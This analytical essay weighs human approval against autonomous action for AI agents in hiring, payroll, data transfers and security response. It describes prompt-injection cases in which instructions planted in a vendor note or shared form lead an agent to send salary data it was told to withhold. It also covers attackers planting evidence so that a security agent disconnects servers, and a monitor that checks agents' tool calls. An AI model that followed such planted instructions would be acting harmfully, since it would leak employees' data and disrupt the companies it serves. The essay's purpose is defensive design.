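In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that by promising that a person will catch those mistakes, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use, and shift the blame onto the employees assigned to watch the algorithms.

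The experiment in Washington supports his first claim, at least for racial bias. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the same researchers and published by Brookings, similarly argues that rules calling for a human in the loop don't address how AI changes the human's own judgement.

Under California's privacy regulations, a technology falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a human reviewer is sufficiently involved. The worker then loses the notice, the explanation and the opt-out or appeal that come with those rules. Ogletree, a law firm, describes this as a way for companies to avoid burdensome compliance work. Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* advises employers to weigh the costs and benefits of involving a reviewer. An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations*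 (2024), would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a person's decision, so companies would have had less to gain from adding a reviewer.

An employer could therefore hire a recruiter who reviews the AI's recommendations and follows nearly all of them. On paper, she might still meet all three conditions. Applicants would lose rights they could have used themselves and get a reviewer who seldom changes anything.

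The usual reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. Despite their discouraging results, Wilson and colleagues list other reasons for keeping people involved: they can adapt to circumstances, be held to account, and give reasons that somebody can challenge. A worker who loses her job can ask a manager why. If she produces a doctor's letter that neither the agent nor the manager had seen, the manager can reverse the decision.

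This reply is convincing about appeals and hearings, where the worker adds information. It is much less convincing about an approval the worker doesn't see, where the manager reads what the agent wrote and clicks a button. So for a dismissal, the employer should send the worker the proposed reasons and give her a few days to respond before asking a manager to decide. The wait does little harm, and her response is more likely to uncover the broken timecard machine than a second look at the agent's report.

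SB 947 also avoids part of Green's problem. A worker whose employer relied primarily on an automated system gets notice and her data even if a person corroborated the result. Human review therefore adds to her rights instead of replacing them, as it can under the privacy regulations. Green would go further and require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before anyone relies on it. Employers could do the same with a screening tool by testing it on past applications.

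### Which decisions need a person

A dismissal is severe, hard to reverse and rarely urgent, and the worker usually has something to say about it. Scheduling an interview has none of the first two features, and if the agent picks a bad time, the applicant can ask for another. Most employment decisions fall somewhere between them:

| Action | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Schedule or move an interview | The agent |
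| Assign ordinary shifts | The agent, with a supervisor who can change them the same day |
| Make a large cut in someone's hours | A manager |
| Reject applicants for a job with a few dozen applicants | A recruiter, who forms her own view before seeing the AI's |
| Reject applicants for a job with thousands | The agent, where the law allows it, under criteria that a recruiter sets, with sample checks and an appeal |
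| Choose whom to hire from the final candidates | A manager |
| Decide on a promotion or an individual pay rise | A manager |
| Discipline, suspend or dismiss a worker | A manager, after hearing from the worker |

The sample checks for mass screening need not take long. Suppose an agent rejects 2,300 applicants and a recruiter spends about 17 hours rereading 200 of their applications, picked at random. These should be mixed with applications the agent accepted, so that she doesn't know its decision. If she finds ten mistakes among the 200, the agent probably rejected about 5% of the 2,300 wrongly, or roughly 115 people, though with a sample this size the true number could be from about 55 to 207. The company can then correct the criteria and run the screening again before it sends any rejections.

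If an agent recommends ten people for ten interview slots and nobody reads the other 2,340 applications, the agent has rejected them, even if its output is called a recommendation. A scheduling agent can also reject people by accident, for example by closing an application when the applicant doesn't answer an invitation within two days. She may be in hospital, or the message may be in her spam folder, so a recruiter should try to reach her before the agent closes her application.

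## Payroll changes and transfers of employee data

An HR agent mostly does clerical work. It looks up records, copies figures between systems, updates details and sends files to the firms that pay and insure the staff. A mistake in this work can cost a worker a month's pay or reveal her medical history, even though the work rarely decides anything about her job.

The risks differ at each step:

| Step | What can go wrong | Can the company put it right? |
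|---|---|---|
| Read a record | The agent opens the wrong person's file, or more of it than the task needs | Usually, if the data goes no further |
| Combine records | The new file reveals something that none of the originals did | Yes, if it deletes the file before anyone else sees it |
| Change a record | An employee's wages go to a thief | Easily until the payroll run, and often not at all afterwards |
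| Send data to a payroll firm, insurer or manager | The wrong recipient gets it, or the right one gets too much | No, because it can't retrieve every copy |

Reading records is the safest step, but an agent can later include anything it reads in something it writes. Limiting which records the agent can open for each task works better than asking a person to approve every lookup.

The risk in combining records is easier to overlook. Suppose a manager receives a report that gives the average salary of a five-person team as $60,000. One person leaves, and the next report gives an average of $58,000 for the remaining four. The manager can now work out that the person who left earned 5 × $60,000 − 4 × $58,000 = $68,000, although neither report contained anyone's salary. A reviewer who approved the reports separately would have missed this because each average looks harmless on its own.

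### How thieves divert a salary

In October 2025, Microsoft described a group of "payroll pirates" that it calls Storm-2657. Since March, the group had taken over 11 accounts at three universities and used them to send fraudulent emails to nearly 6,000 addresses. Some of the emails warned of an illness on campus and linked to a fake login page, which collected passwords and one-time login codes. Once inside an account, the group set up a mailbox rule that deleted messages from Workday, the HR software, so employees never saw the warning that their bank details had changed. The group also registered its own phones to receive future login codes.

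Another group targeted employees in Canada, and its method would work on an HR agent too. According to Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755*, the thieves wrote to HR from the employee's real email account with the subject line "Question about direct deposit". They had already set up a rule to hide any message that contained "direct deposit" or "bank". In one case HR replied with instructions for changing the account, and the thief followed them and took a paycheck. If HR had replied to ask whether the request was genuine, only the thief would have seen the question.

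Nobody has a good count of how often criminals redirect employees' pay. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, but those figures include other frauds, such as fake payment instructions for house purchases. The FBI classifies thefts by someone who logs in as the victim as account takeover. Its *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million in losses between January and late November 2025, but doesn't separate payroll from bank accounts. An older FBI notice, *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam*, reports 1,053 complaints between January 2018 and June 2019 about emails asking HR to redirect a salary, with an average loss of $7,904.

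Banks can sometimes freeze stolen money. The FBI took up 3,900 cases in 2025 and helped freeze 58% of the money, but the average attempted theft in those cases was nearly $300,000. Banks and the FBI may make less effort to recover a stolen salary, and the theft may go unnoticed until payday. In *Deanna Dorsey v. Northern Light Health et al* (2022), a Maine Supreme Judicial Court case, thieves had diverted the pay of 11 hospital employees, including $8,432.98 owed to an anesthesiologist. The employer found out only when two of her colleagues reported that their pay was missing, and it recovered $79.65 of hers.

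The hospital refused to pay the employee again. More than four years after the fraudulent email, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court ruled that the hospital had to, because wages that never reach an employee don't count as paid. The hospital accepted that she wasn't at fault, so the court didn't decide who bears the loss when an employee has been careless with her password.

### Confirming a change through a separate channel

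Suppose an HR agent recommends that the payroll officer approve a request, and reports that it came from the employee's work account and that her name and employee number match the records. All of this would still be true even if a thief controlled her mailbox.

A rule from probability shows how little the officer learns from such a summary:

odds of fraud after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the request is fraudulent ÷ chance of the evidence if it is honest)

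A thief who has taken over an employee's mailbox will almost always write from the right account under the right name, just as the employee would, so those details barely change the probability of fraud. If it was one in 200 before the officer read the summary, it is still about one in 200 afterwards, however carefully she read it. The summary helps more against a thief who writes from a lookalike address, if it shows the address.

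A phone call to the employee is much stronger evidence, because she knows whether she sent the request. If calls expose 95% of frauds, a request that passes this check has about a one in 4,000 chance of being fraudulent. In a case the Maryland Attorney General described in 2021, a payroll manager prevented a theft just by trying to confirm the change.

The call to confirm a change has to use a channel that a thief with access to the employee's email doesn't also control. Nacha's *Reducing Fraud and Errors in Payroll Initiation* (2024), a checklist from the body that sets the rules for US direct deposits, tells companies to confirm changes this way, using contact information they already have. It lists approval of the payment as a later step, so a company that has an officer approve the agent's proposal but never asks the employee has skipped the confirmation.

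A full procedure for the bank change could work like this:

1. **The agent enters the new account number as pending.** The old account stays in use.
2. **The payroll system notifies the employee by text and email.** Email alone isn't enough. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Employee Self-Service Websites to Steal Victim Information and Funds* (2025) warns that thieves send victims thousands of spam messages to bury a genuine warning.
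3. **The officer phones the employee on a number that was on file well before the request.** A number in the email, or one that somebody added last week, may be the thief's.
4. **She asks the employee for the last four digits of the new account.** If she read them out instead, an employee who had asked for a change might say yes without noticing that the number was wrong.
5. **She approves that account number only.** If the number in the agent's tool call changes afterwards, the system has to ask her again.
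6. **If she can't reach the employee before the payroll run, the salary goes to the old account.** If the employee has closed it, the company can give her a cheque in person.

At the loss and fraud rate assumed in the earlier cost calculation, these calls would cost much less than the fraud they prevent. A company with too many requests to call about could automate the confirmation, for instance through an app on a phone that the employee registered long ago. The officer would then receive only the changes that employees deny or don't respond to.

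The payroll system should hold every new account number until the employee confirms it, whether the change came from an agent, a clerk or a self-service portal. In the university and hospital thefts, the thieves changed the details through such a portal without asking anyone in HR. The Canadian thieves turned to Workday when they couldn't persuade HR to make the change.

Other systems may hold clues that the officer can't see. Microsoft shows logs from one case in which a new mailbox rule and a payroll change appeared on the same day. Neither is suspicious alone, but together they are a good reason to hold the change. The receiving bank can also notice when several people's wages arrive in one account. Nacha has made this easier since March 2026 by requiring employers to label wage payments "PAYROLL", though the bank doesn't have to act on what it notices.

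### When the last step looks harmless

A phone call can confirm whether an employee wants her salary paid into a new account. A call is less useful for checking a transfer of employee data, because the recipient may be genuine and the problem may be what the file contains.

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure, because a permitted action completes a workflow that the user had forbidden.

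Suppose an HR manager wants a quote for group life insurance and tells the agent to send the insurer department totals only. An attacker has planted a request for "supporting rows" in a form in the shared folder. The agent copies the names, birth dates and salaries of 412 employees into payroll_summary.csv and, several steps later, asks the payroll officer to approve emailing that file to the insurer. She knows the insurer and was expecting the email, so she would probably say yes. An agent could make the same mistake without an attacker if it misunderstood what the manager meant by totals.

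Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
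| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the full log, with the relevant events linked and their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the combined consequence seems to have helped further, but this is uncertain with only 20 people per screen. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the full log, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. There is slightly stronger evidence that people decided faster, by an estimated 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

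Better screens also have drawbacks when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose five in every 1,000 transfers are unsafe and reviewers behave as they did in the study. For every 1,000 transfers, replacing the short description with the statement of consequences would stop about 1.5 more unsafe ones, but reviewers would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. That is worthwhile if each unsafe transfer exposes 412 salaries, but not if it exposes a list of desk numbers. Real reviewers, who rarely see an attack, would probably refuse fewer harmless requests.

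Showing the combined consequence didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the full log or the combined statement. If the agent had copied the salaries into one file, merged that into a second and attached a third, a single sentence might not have made clear how the salaries reached the attachment.

### What the approval screen must show

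For the insurer's file, an ordinary prompt would ask whether to send payroll_summary.csv to the insurer. A useful one would contain this:

| Item | What the officer sees | Why she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Send department totals only" | She may not have written it, and the agent's paraphrase may leave out "only" |
| Exact action | The file, the full email address and anyone copied in | She is approving the tool call that will run |
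| Contents | 412 rows with names, birth dates and salaries | The file name doesn't show what is in the file |
| Origin | Each earlier file and the records it came from | She can check where the data entered |
| Combined consequence | The insurer would receive the salary and birth date of 412 named employees | She doesn't have to piece it together from a log |
| Gaps | Any step that the system failed to record | She shouldn't mistake missing evidence for a clean history |

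Most of these items follow from four design principles that Hossain and colleagues propose: repeat the user's intent, show the exact action, state its combined consequence and make every claim checkable. The file's contents need their own row because its origin alone can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues' system records everything the agent used to make a new file as a source of that file. This rule is cautious, but it also links a harmless table of department totals to individual salaries. The officer therefore has to see whether the file still contains rows for individual employees.

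The agent shouldn't write the statement of consequences, because planted instructions that make it copy the salaries could also make it say the file contains only totals. Hossain and colleagues instead built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects. In a test of 120 violations, it raised an alert for 107, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It also raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases.

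The monitor can also block transfers without involving a person. When it did so in tests, unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to 7 on another, while each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Both agents ran on small, older models, so the number of attacks that succeeded without the monitor is weak evidence of how current models would perform. The monitor also needs complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every case it couldn't assess, only 76.7% of harmless tasks went through. HR data often passes through spreadsheets and email attachments, so such gaps seem likely.

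The monitor's statement can also be wrong, and it is unknown how often people would notice, because nobody in the study saw a wrong one. For a large transfer of salaries or medical data, the officer should open the file herself. She should also be able to choose "send the totals instead", because a busy person who can only answer yes or no may approve a bad file just to get the quote.

### Data actions that need no approval

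An officer who has to approve every lookup will have less attention for the insurer's file. Standing rules can cover most routine actions:

- telling an employee her own leave balance after she has logged in
- showing her own payslip, with most of the account number hidden
- telling a manager which days the team will be away, without the reasons
- drafting a letter that stays in a folder until somebody sends it
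- sending the monthly file to the payroll firm, if the recipient and columns match last month's and the number of employees is about the same

Somebody else seeing an employee's leave balance would do little harm, and approving every request for a balance would take a lot of time. If 1,000 employees each ask twice a year and each approval takes two minutes, the officer spends about 67 hours a year on approvals, and employees wait for a number they could have had at once.

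Software could also learn the rules from people's earlier choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations, and a model predicted 85.1% of their choices. That accuracy may be good enough for entertainment preferences, but the model gets about one choice in seven wrong, and the paper also found that people often grant more access than they should. In HR, the person clicking "allow" is usually sharing somebody else's data. The company should write the rules for salaries and medical records itself.

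Changing an employee's phone number needs as much care as changing their bank account, even though it looks routine. If an agent can replace the number without confirmation, a thief can change it first, wait a few weeks and then request a new bank account. When the officer phones the number on file to check the request, the thief will answer. The company should confirm a new phone number through the old one or in person.

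## Security response: the cost of waiting and the cost of acting alone

Because an attacker can spread while an analyst considers a request for approval, some security products isolate hacked computers without asking. An attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, shows where an approval would have fallen. Microsoft, whose Defender software handled the attack, gives the times:

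| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 to 09:22 | An employee opens a malicious file, which contacts the attacker's server and fetches more code |
| 09:23:20 | The new code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Defender settles on isolating the computer |
| *Between these two times* | *An approval gate would hold the action here* |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation |
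| 09:25:28 | The computer can communicate only with Defender |

The response took 128 seconds from the alerts to the computer's isolation: 102 to decide, 14 to start and 12 to cut the computer off. If an analyst had needed 15 minutes to approve it, the isolation would have finished at about 09:40. If breakout times are exponentially distributed, as assumed earlier, the extra wait raises the chance that an attacker reaches a second system before the isolation finishes from about 7% to about 45%.

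This attacker may have been slower than that. Microsoft saw no attempt to reach another machine before or after the isolation, so nobody knows what harm a 15-minute wait would have done to QNET. The 128 seconds also exclude any time before the alerts. The employee could have opened the file up to 53 minutes earlier, and removing an approval gate would not shorten that delay.

### How much time attackers leave

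CrowdStrike reported the average breakout time of 29 minutes and found that criminals moved 65% faster in 2025 than in the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Defender would also have been too slow to stop that attack if it had responded as it did at QNET. Stopping an attack that fast requires defences already in place, such as a network that never lets a sales laptop connect to the payroll server.

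Attackers can also do serious harm before they move beyond the first machine. In one intrusion, the attacker began stealing data within four minutes of gaining access. If the sales laptop holds customer files, an attacker can steal them without reaching another machine.

Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and then hand the access to another group, which may deploy ransomware (software that locks a company's files until it pays). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, puts the median time between first access and hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

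The second group can start work well after the 22-second hand-off. The hand-off is that fast because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. In a case described in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. An analyst who saw the infection alert would have had time to approve isolating the infected machine. But such an alert looks routine and may sit in a queue for longer than 70 minutes. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as signs that a second intrusion is coming.

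Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and many other intrusions are slow. The median attacker went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean workers who got jobs under false identities. Companies that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days to find it. A 15-minute approval would have lengthened the attacker's stay in those cases by about 0.1%.

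However, an attacker who has been inside a network for a long time can still act quickly. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution in which the attacker already controlled an administrator's account and began by exploring the network. An attacker with that access could explore for days and then deploy ransomware everywhere within minutes. Whether an analyst has time to think therefore depends more on what the attacker could do in the next 15 minutes with his current access than on how long he has been inside.

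In an older case from Microsoft, attackers tried to encrypt a company's computers about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so the attempt failed on the computers it protected, but they tried again later that day with other accounts. In a slow intrusion, acting at once can be a mistake because it alerts the attacker. If a spy has been inside for four months, an analyst may prefer to find every account the spy controls and cut them all off together.

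### What AI attackers can do

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had no deliberately planted way in and had stronger security than an earlier one that a model beat in April. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

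These attacks took hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a security team had noticed the model in its first hour, a 15-minute wait for approval would probably have left plenty of time to stop it from taking full control, though it might have entered other machines before it was stopped.

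The network's computers ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to alerts. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the results as a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

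The low price of these attacks may matter more for approval gates than their speed. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 59 attempts, which can all run at once, even in the middle of the night. If each one sets off alerts, the analyst faces a queue that no human attacker could have produced so cheaply, and the last request waits far longer than 15 minutes. The NCSC expects models that anyone can download to gain similar abilities during 2027, at which point attackers would no longer need OpenAI's safeguards to fail.

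### How automatic containment works

Microsoft says that attack disruption, the feature that isolated the computer at QNET, combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It then identifies and contains the computers and accounts that the attacker controls.

Combining alerts can raise confidence quickly. Suppose one in 1,000 computers that behave oddly is under attack, and that each kind of alert is 100 times as likely on an attacked computer as on a healthy one. One alert then raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 9%, by the odds rule used earlier for bank changes. A second raises it to 91%, and a third to 99.9%.

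The calculation holds only if the alerts are independent. At QNET, both engines reacted within the same second to the same burst of activity. If an unusual but harmless program can set off both, the second alert adds much less evidence than calculated.

Evidence from other companies also helps. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes TITAN, a Microsoft system that scores files, internet addresses and email senders from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). TITAN starts an unknown item at 0.5 and repeatedly resets its score to the average of the items connected to it. If an internet address appears in two confirmed attacks and one unexplained alert, with equally weighted links, its score rises in the first round to (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.83. The links weaken with age, and TITAN drops an internet address after 12 hours, because attackers change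 addresses and an innocent company may have the old one the next day. TITAN updates only once an hour, so it supplies background information for a decision that takes seconds.

Once the evidence is strong enough, Defender can take one of several actions:

- **Isolate a computer.** It loses all its connections except those to security services and any others that the company has exempted.
- **Contain a device.** Defender blocks communication to and from a suspicious device.
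- **Disable an account.** Neither the attacker nor the employee can use it.
- **Contain an account.** Defender temporarily blocks it from spreading to other computers or encrypting their files remotely.

An analyst can undo these actions from the incident's page by releasing the device or re-enabling the account, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. Isolation also expires after a time, so an employee doesn't lose the use of her laptop for a week because everyone forgot to release it. But if nobody has cleaned the laptop by then, it reconnects with the attacker's software still on it.

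Other software can undo a containment by accident. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a program could reactivate an account that Defender disabled during an attack.

The settings are also easy to misread. A company can choose how much Defender does by itself, but attack disruption acts without approval even at the level called "semi", where a manager might expect Defender to ask before it contains anything. To prevent that, the company has to exclude a group of computers from automated responses altogether, which Microsoft advises against except for a few.

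### How often the software is wrong

Microsoft says that Defender isolates a computer only when its confidence reaches a threshold maintained at 99% precision. At that level, 99 of every 100 isolations respond to a real attack. Precision doesn't measure the share of attacks that Defender stops, because it counts only the cases in which Defender acted. A system that acted only on the most obvious attacks could have perfect precision and still miss most attacks.

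The evidence for the 99% figure is reasonable but not strong. Freitas and Gharib, who both work at Microsoft, say that customer feedback and manual checks by security experts confirm it. An employee whose laptop stops working for an hour may never find out why, so some mistakes probably go unreported. TITAN's scores are less accurate, with average precision between 82% and 99% across 12 regions. Containment can still be right 99% of the time if it acts only on the clearest cases, but then it leaves more doubtful cases alone, including some real attacks.

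Microsoft says that its attack disruption feature stops ransomware in an average of three minutes and disabled nearly half a million accounts within a few months. If 1% of those accounts were disabled by mistake, about 5,000 people lost access.

By the earlier calculation, isolating an ordinary laptop immediately would still be the better choice even if the true error rate were ten or twenty times what Microsoft reports.

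### Should a person still approve containment?

Several security leaders argued at RSAC, a large industry conference, in March 2026 that human approval is becoming a liability. Their argument, as IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports it, can be set out like this:

1. An attack can do its damage before a person answers. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, called human approval "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning an attack by AI agents.
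2. Controls that depend on people are less reliable than automated ones. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said that companies rely most on technical controls they can prove over time.
3. Software is accurate enough to make some decisions alone. Shaun Khalfan, the security chief of PayPal, said that his company already does without people in "some high-confidence use cases".
4. The company can cheaply undo a wrong decision.
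5. So in those cases, waiting for approval does more harm than good.

IT Brew doesn't quote anyone on the fourth point, but the argument depends on it, because being fast and usually right wouldn't be enough if a mistake could shut down a hospital.

DeSouza, who sells automated defences, is right about the fastest attacks, but most intrusions that Mandiant investigated lasted days, and AISI's models needed hours. An analyst who sees an alert usually can't tell a fast attack from a slow one, so when the response causes as little disruption as isolating a laptop, the company may as well treat every attack as fast.

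Smith's claim fits Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers weren't security analysts, though, and people who investigate attacks for a living should do better. Her point about proof is strongest for simple controls such as firewall rules, which a company can test thoroughly because they do the same thing every time. An AI agent reads the evidence and chooses between several actions, so its good choices last month are weaker proof that it will respond well to an attack it hasn't seen before.

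Two other security leaders aren't ready to remove people. Erez Yalon, who leads research at the security company Checkmarx, said many organisations' security isn't mature enough to support hiring more staff, let alone handing control to AI. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, wouldn't let an agent lead his defences today, but he sees preparing for it as part of his job because criminals will use the technology too.

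Khalfan and Yalon disagree less than it seems. Khalfan was talking about selected cases, while Yalon was objecting to removing people completely. A company can isolate laptops automatically without letting an agent run its whole defence.

Yalon's objection still applies to those selected cases. An agent can spare the server that handles all orders only if somebody has recorded which server that is. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout makes a similar point in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, a set of reactions to an NCSC proposal for AI agents that defend in real time. He supports the idea, but warns that AI can't make up for a company's ignorance of its own systems, and that in hospitals, factories and public services a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack.

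Randall Degges, of the software security company Snyk, suggested that each company log its AI's decisions, have a person judge whether she would have made the same ones, and stop requiring human approval as agreement approaches 100%.

This is a good test, but it needs many cases. If an analyst agrees with the agent 20 times out of 20, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 14%. She would have to agree about 300 times in a row before the company could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. She should record her own decision before seeing the agent's, and the company should score each kind of action separately, since 300 correct decisions about laptops show very little about servers.

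### When the defence does the damage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its security software. The update's new instructions for spotting attacks called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the update didn't repair the damage. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

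The CrowdStrike outage shows what can go wrong when defenders hurry, although no AI agent was involved. Customers could already choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software until others had tried the new one. But the kind of update that caused the outage bypassed that choice and went to everyone at once, to protect customers against new attack techniques as soon as possible.

Requiring human approval probably wouldn't have helped. CrowdStrike's own checking program had passed the file, and a manager who looked at it would have had little chance of noticing a missing twenty-first input. Installing the file on one ordinary Windows computer would have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. The last customers wait longer for protection,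 but a fault should show up while it affects only a few machines.

Security software also damages healthy systems when it mistakes them for infected ones. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to identify an essential Windows file as a virus and remove it. Computers at hospitals, police forces and companies began restarting repeatedly.

In April 2025 Microsoft cancelled some login tokens as a precaution because it had stored them in its logs by mistake. The cancellation set off warnings that the users' passwords might have leaked, and these warnings locked employees at many organisations out of their accounts, though no attacker had touched the accounts.

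In both cases, a single error caused many false alarms at once. This seriously limits how much a company can rely on a precision of 99%, because the wrong isolations, one in every 100 on average, may not be spread evenly over the year. The company could have none for eleven months and then lose the use of half its laptops in one morning.

#### Attackers who want a lockout

Attackers can also set off defences on purpose. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an employee's username can lock her out. In 2017, banking malware called QakBot locked many employees out of their companies' networks, apparently as a side effect of trying passwords on other accounts in order to spread.

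An AI agent gives attackers more ways to do this, because it reads emails, logs and support tickets that outsiders can influence. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, warns in IT-Online that an attacker could use such text to push an agent towards a particular action. Someone could then stop a company from taking orders without breaking into its order server, by planting evidence that the server was under attack so that the agent disconnects it. The 99% figure is little reassurance here, since it describes performance against attackers who mostly try to avoid detection.

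Locking out the defenders is especially useful to an attacker. Help Net Security reports that in some break-ins Mandiant investigated, attackers who had stolen powerful accounts changed the passwords so that the company's staff couldn't use them in the emergency. If an agent can disable any administrator's account, an attacker who misleads it may be able to lock out staff without stealing any accounts.

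### Which actions to automate and which to hold

According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), speakers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 broadly agreed that companies should automate frequent, reversible defensive tasks and keep human approval for those that could disrupt the business or do permanent damage. Slankamenac makes a similar recommendation, and adds that a company's leaders should decide beforehand which processes can tolerate an agent that acts immediately and is wrong perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. At that rate, a company that isolates 50 laptops a month would isolate one by mistake about every month or two.

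Applied to common security actions, the rule gives something like this:

| Action | What a mistake does | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collect logs and other evidence | Almost nothing | The agent |
| End one login session | One person has to log in again | The agent |
| Isolate one office laptop | One person loses part of a day's work | The agent, with a time limit |
| Disable one ordinary account | One person can't work until somebody restores it | The agent, with a prompt check by an analyst |
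| Disable an administrator's account | The defenders may lose access they need | An analyst, unless other administrators can still get in |
| Isolate an identity server | Many employees may be unable to log in | An analyst, while the agent blocks the suspicious traffic |
| Reset every password in the company | Everyone loses time, and some people can't work | A senior manager, on an analyst's advice |
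| Erase a computer | Files and evidence disappear | An analyst |
| Disconnect a medical device or factory controller | Somebody may get hurt | The people who run the equipment |

The identity server is the hardest of these. It checks who may log in and what they may use, so attackers often target it. THE Journal's *Reports Point to Domain Controllers as Prime Ransomware Targets* (2025) cites Microsoft data showing that attackers breach an identity server in more than 78% of human-operated ransomware attacks and use it as the main means of spreading the ransomware in 35%. Waiting is therefore dangerous, but isolating the server can stop a whole company from working. The disruption depends partly on how many identity servers the organization has. The educational institution in Microsoft's case had 11 and could probably have managed without one for an hour, but a small firm may have only one.

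In the earlier server example, a 15-minute wait for approval was worthwhile at a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the chance were 1%, approval would be worthwhile only if isolating the server by mistake cost more than about $9 million. A company shouldn't assume that 1% applies to its servers, though, because Defender's automatic isolation covers only workstations, and servers routinely do many things that would look alarming on a laptop, such as running commands on hundreds of other machines.

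Partial containment can greatly reduce the expected cost of waiting for approval. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*, Defender can restrict a critical server according to its role, blocking the connections involved in the attack while the server continues its normal work. Suppose this block reduces the chance of the attack spreading during the 15-minute wait by 80%, and costs $5,000 if the alert is false. Even with a 1% chance of a false alarm, asking an analyst before full isolation would then be worthwhile if isolating the server by mistake cost more than about $1.8 million, compared with $9 million without the block. The agent should therefore apply the narrow block immediately and ask for approval before fully isolating the server.

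Administrators' accounts can be treated the same way. Microsoft has extended attack disruption to predict which accounts an attacker will use next and restrict them first, including those of the most powerful administrators. A prediction is weaker evidence than an attack in progress, so more of these restrictions will affect accounts that nobody was going to misuse. The restrictions need to be narrow enough that administrators can keep defending the network, and the agent should have no control over at least one emergency account.

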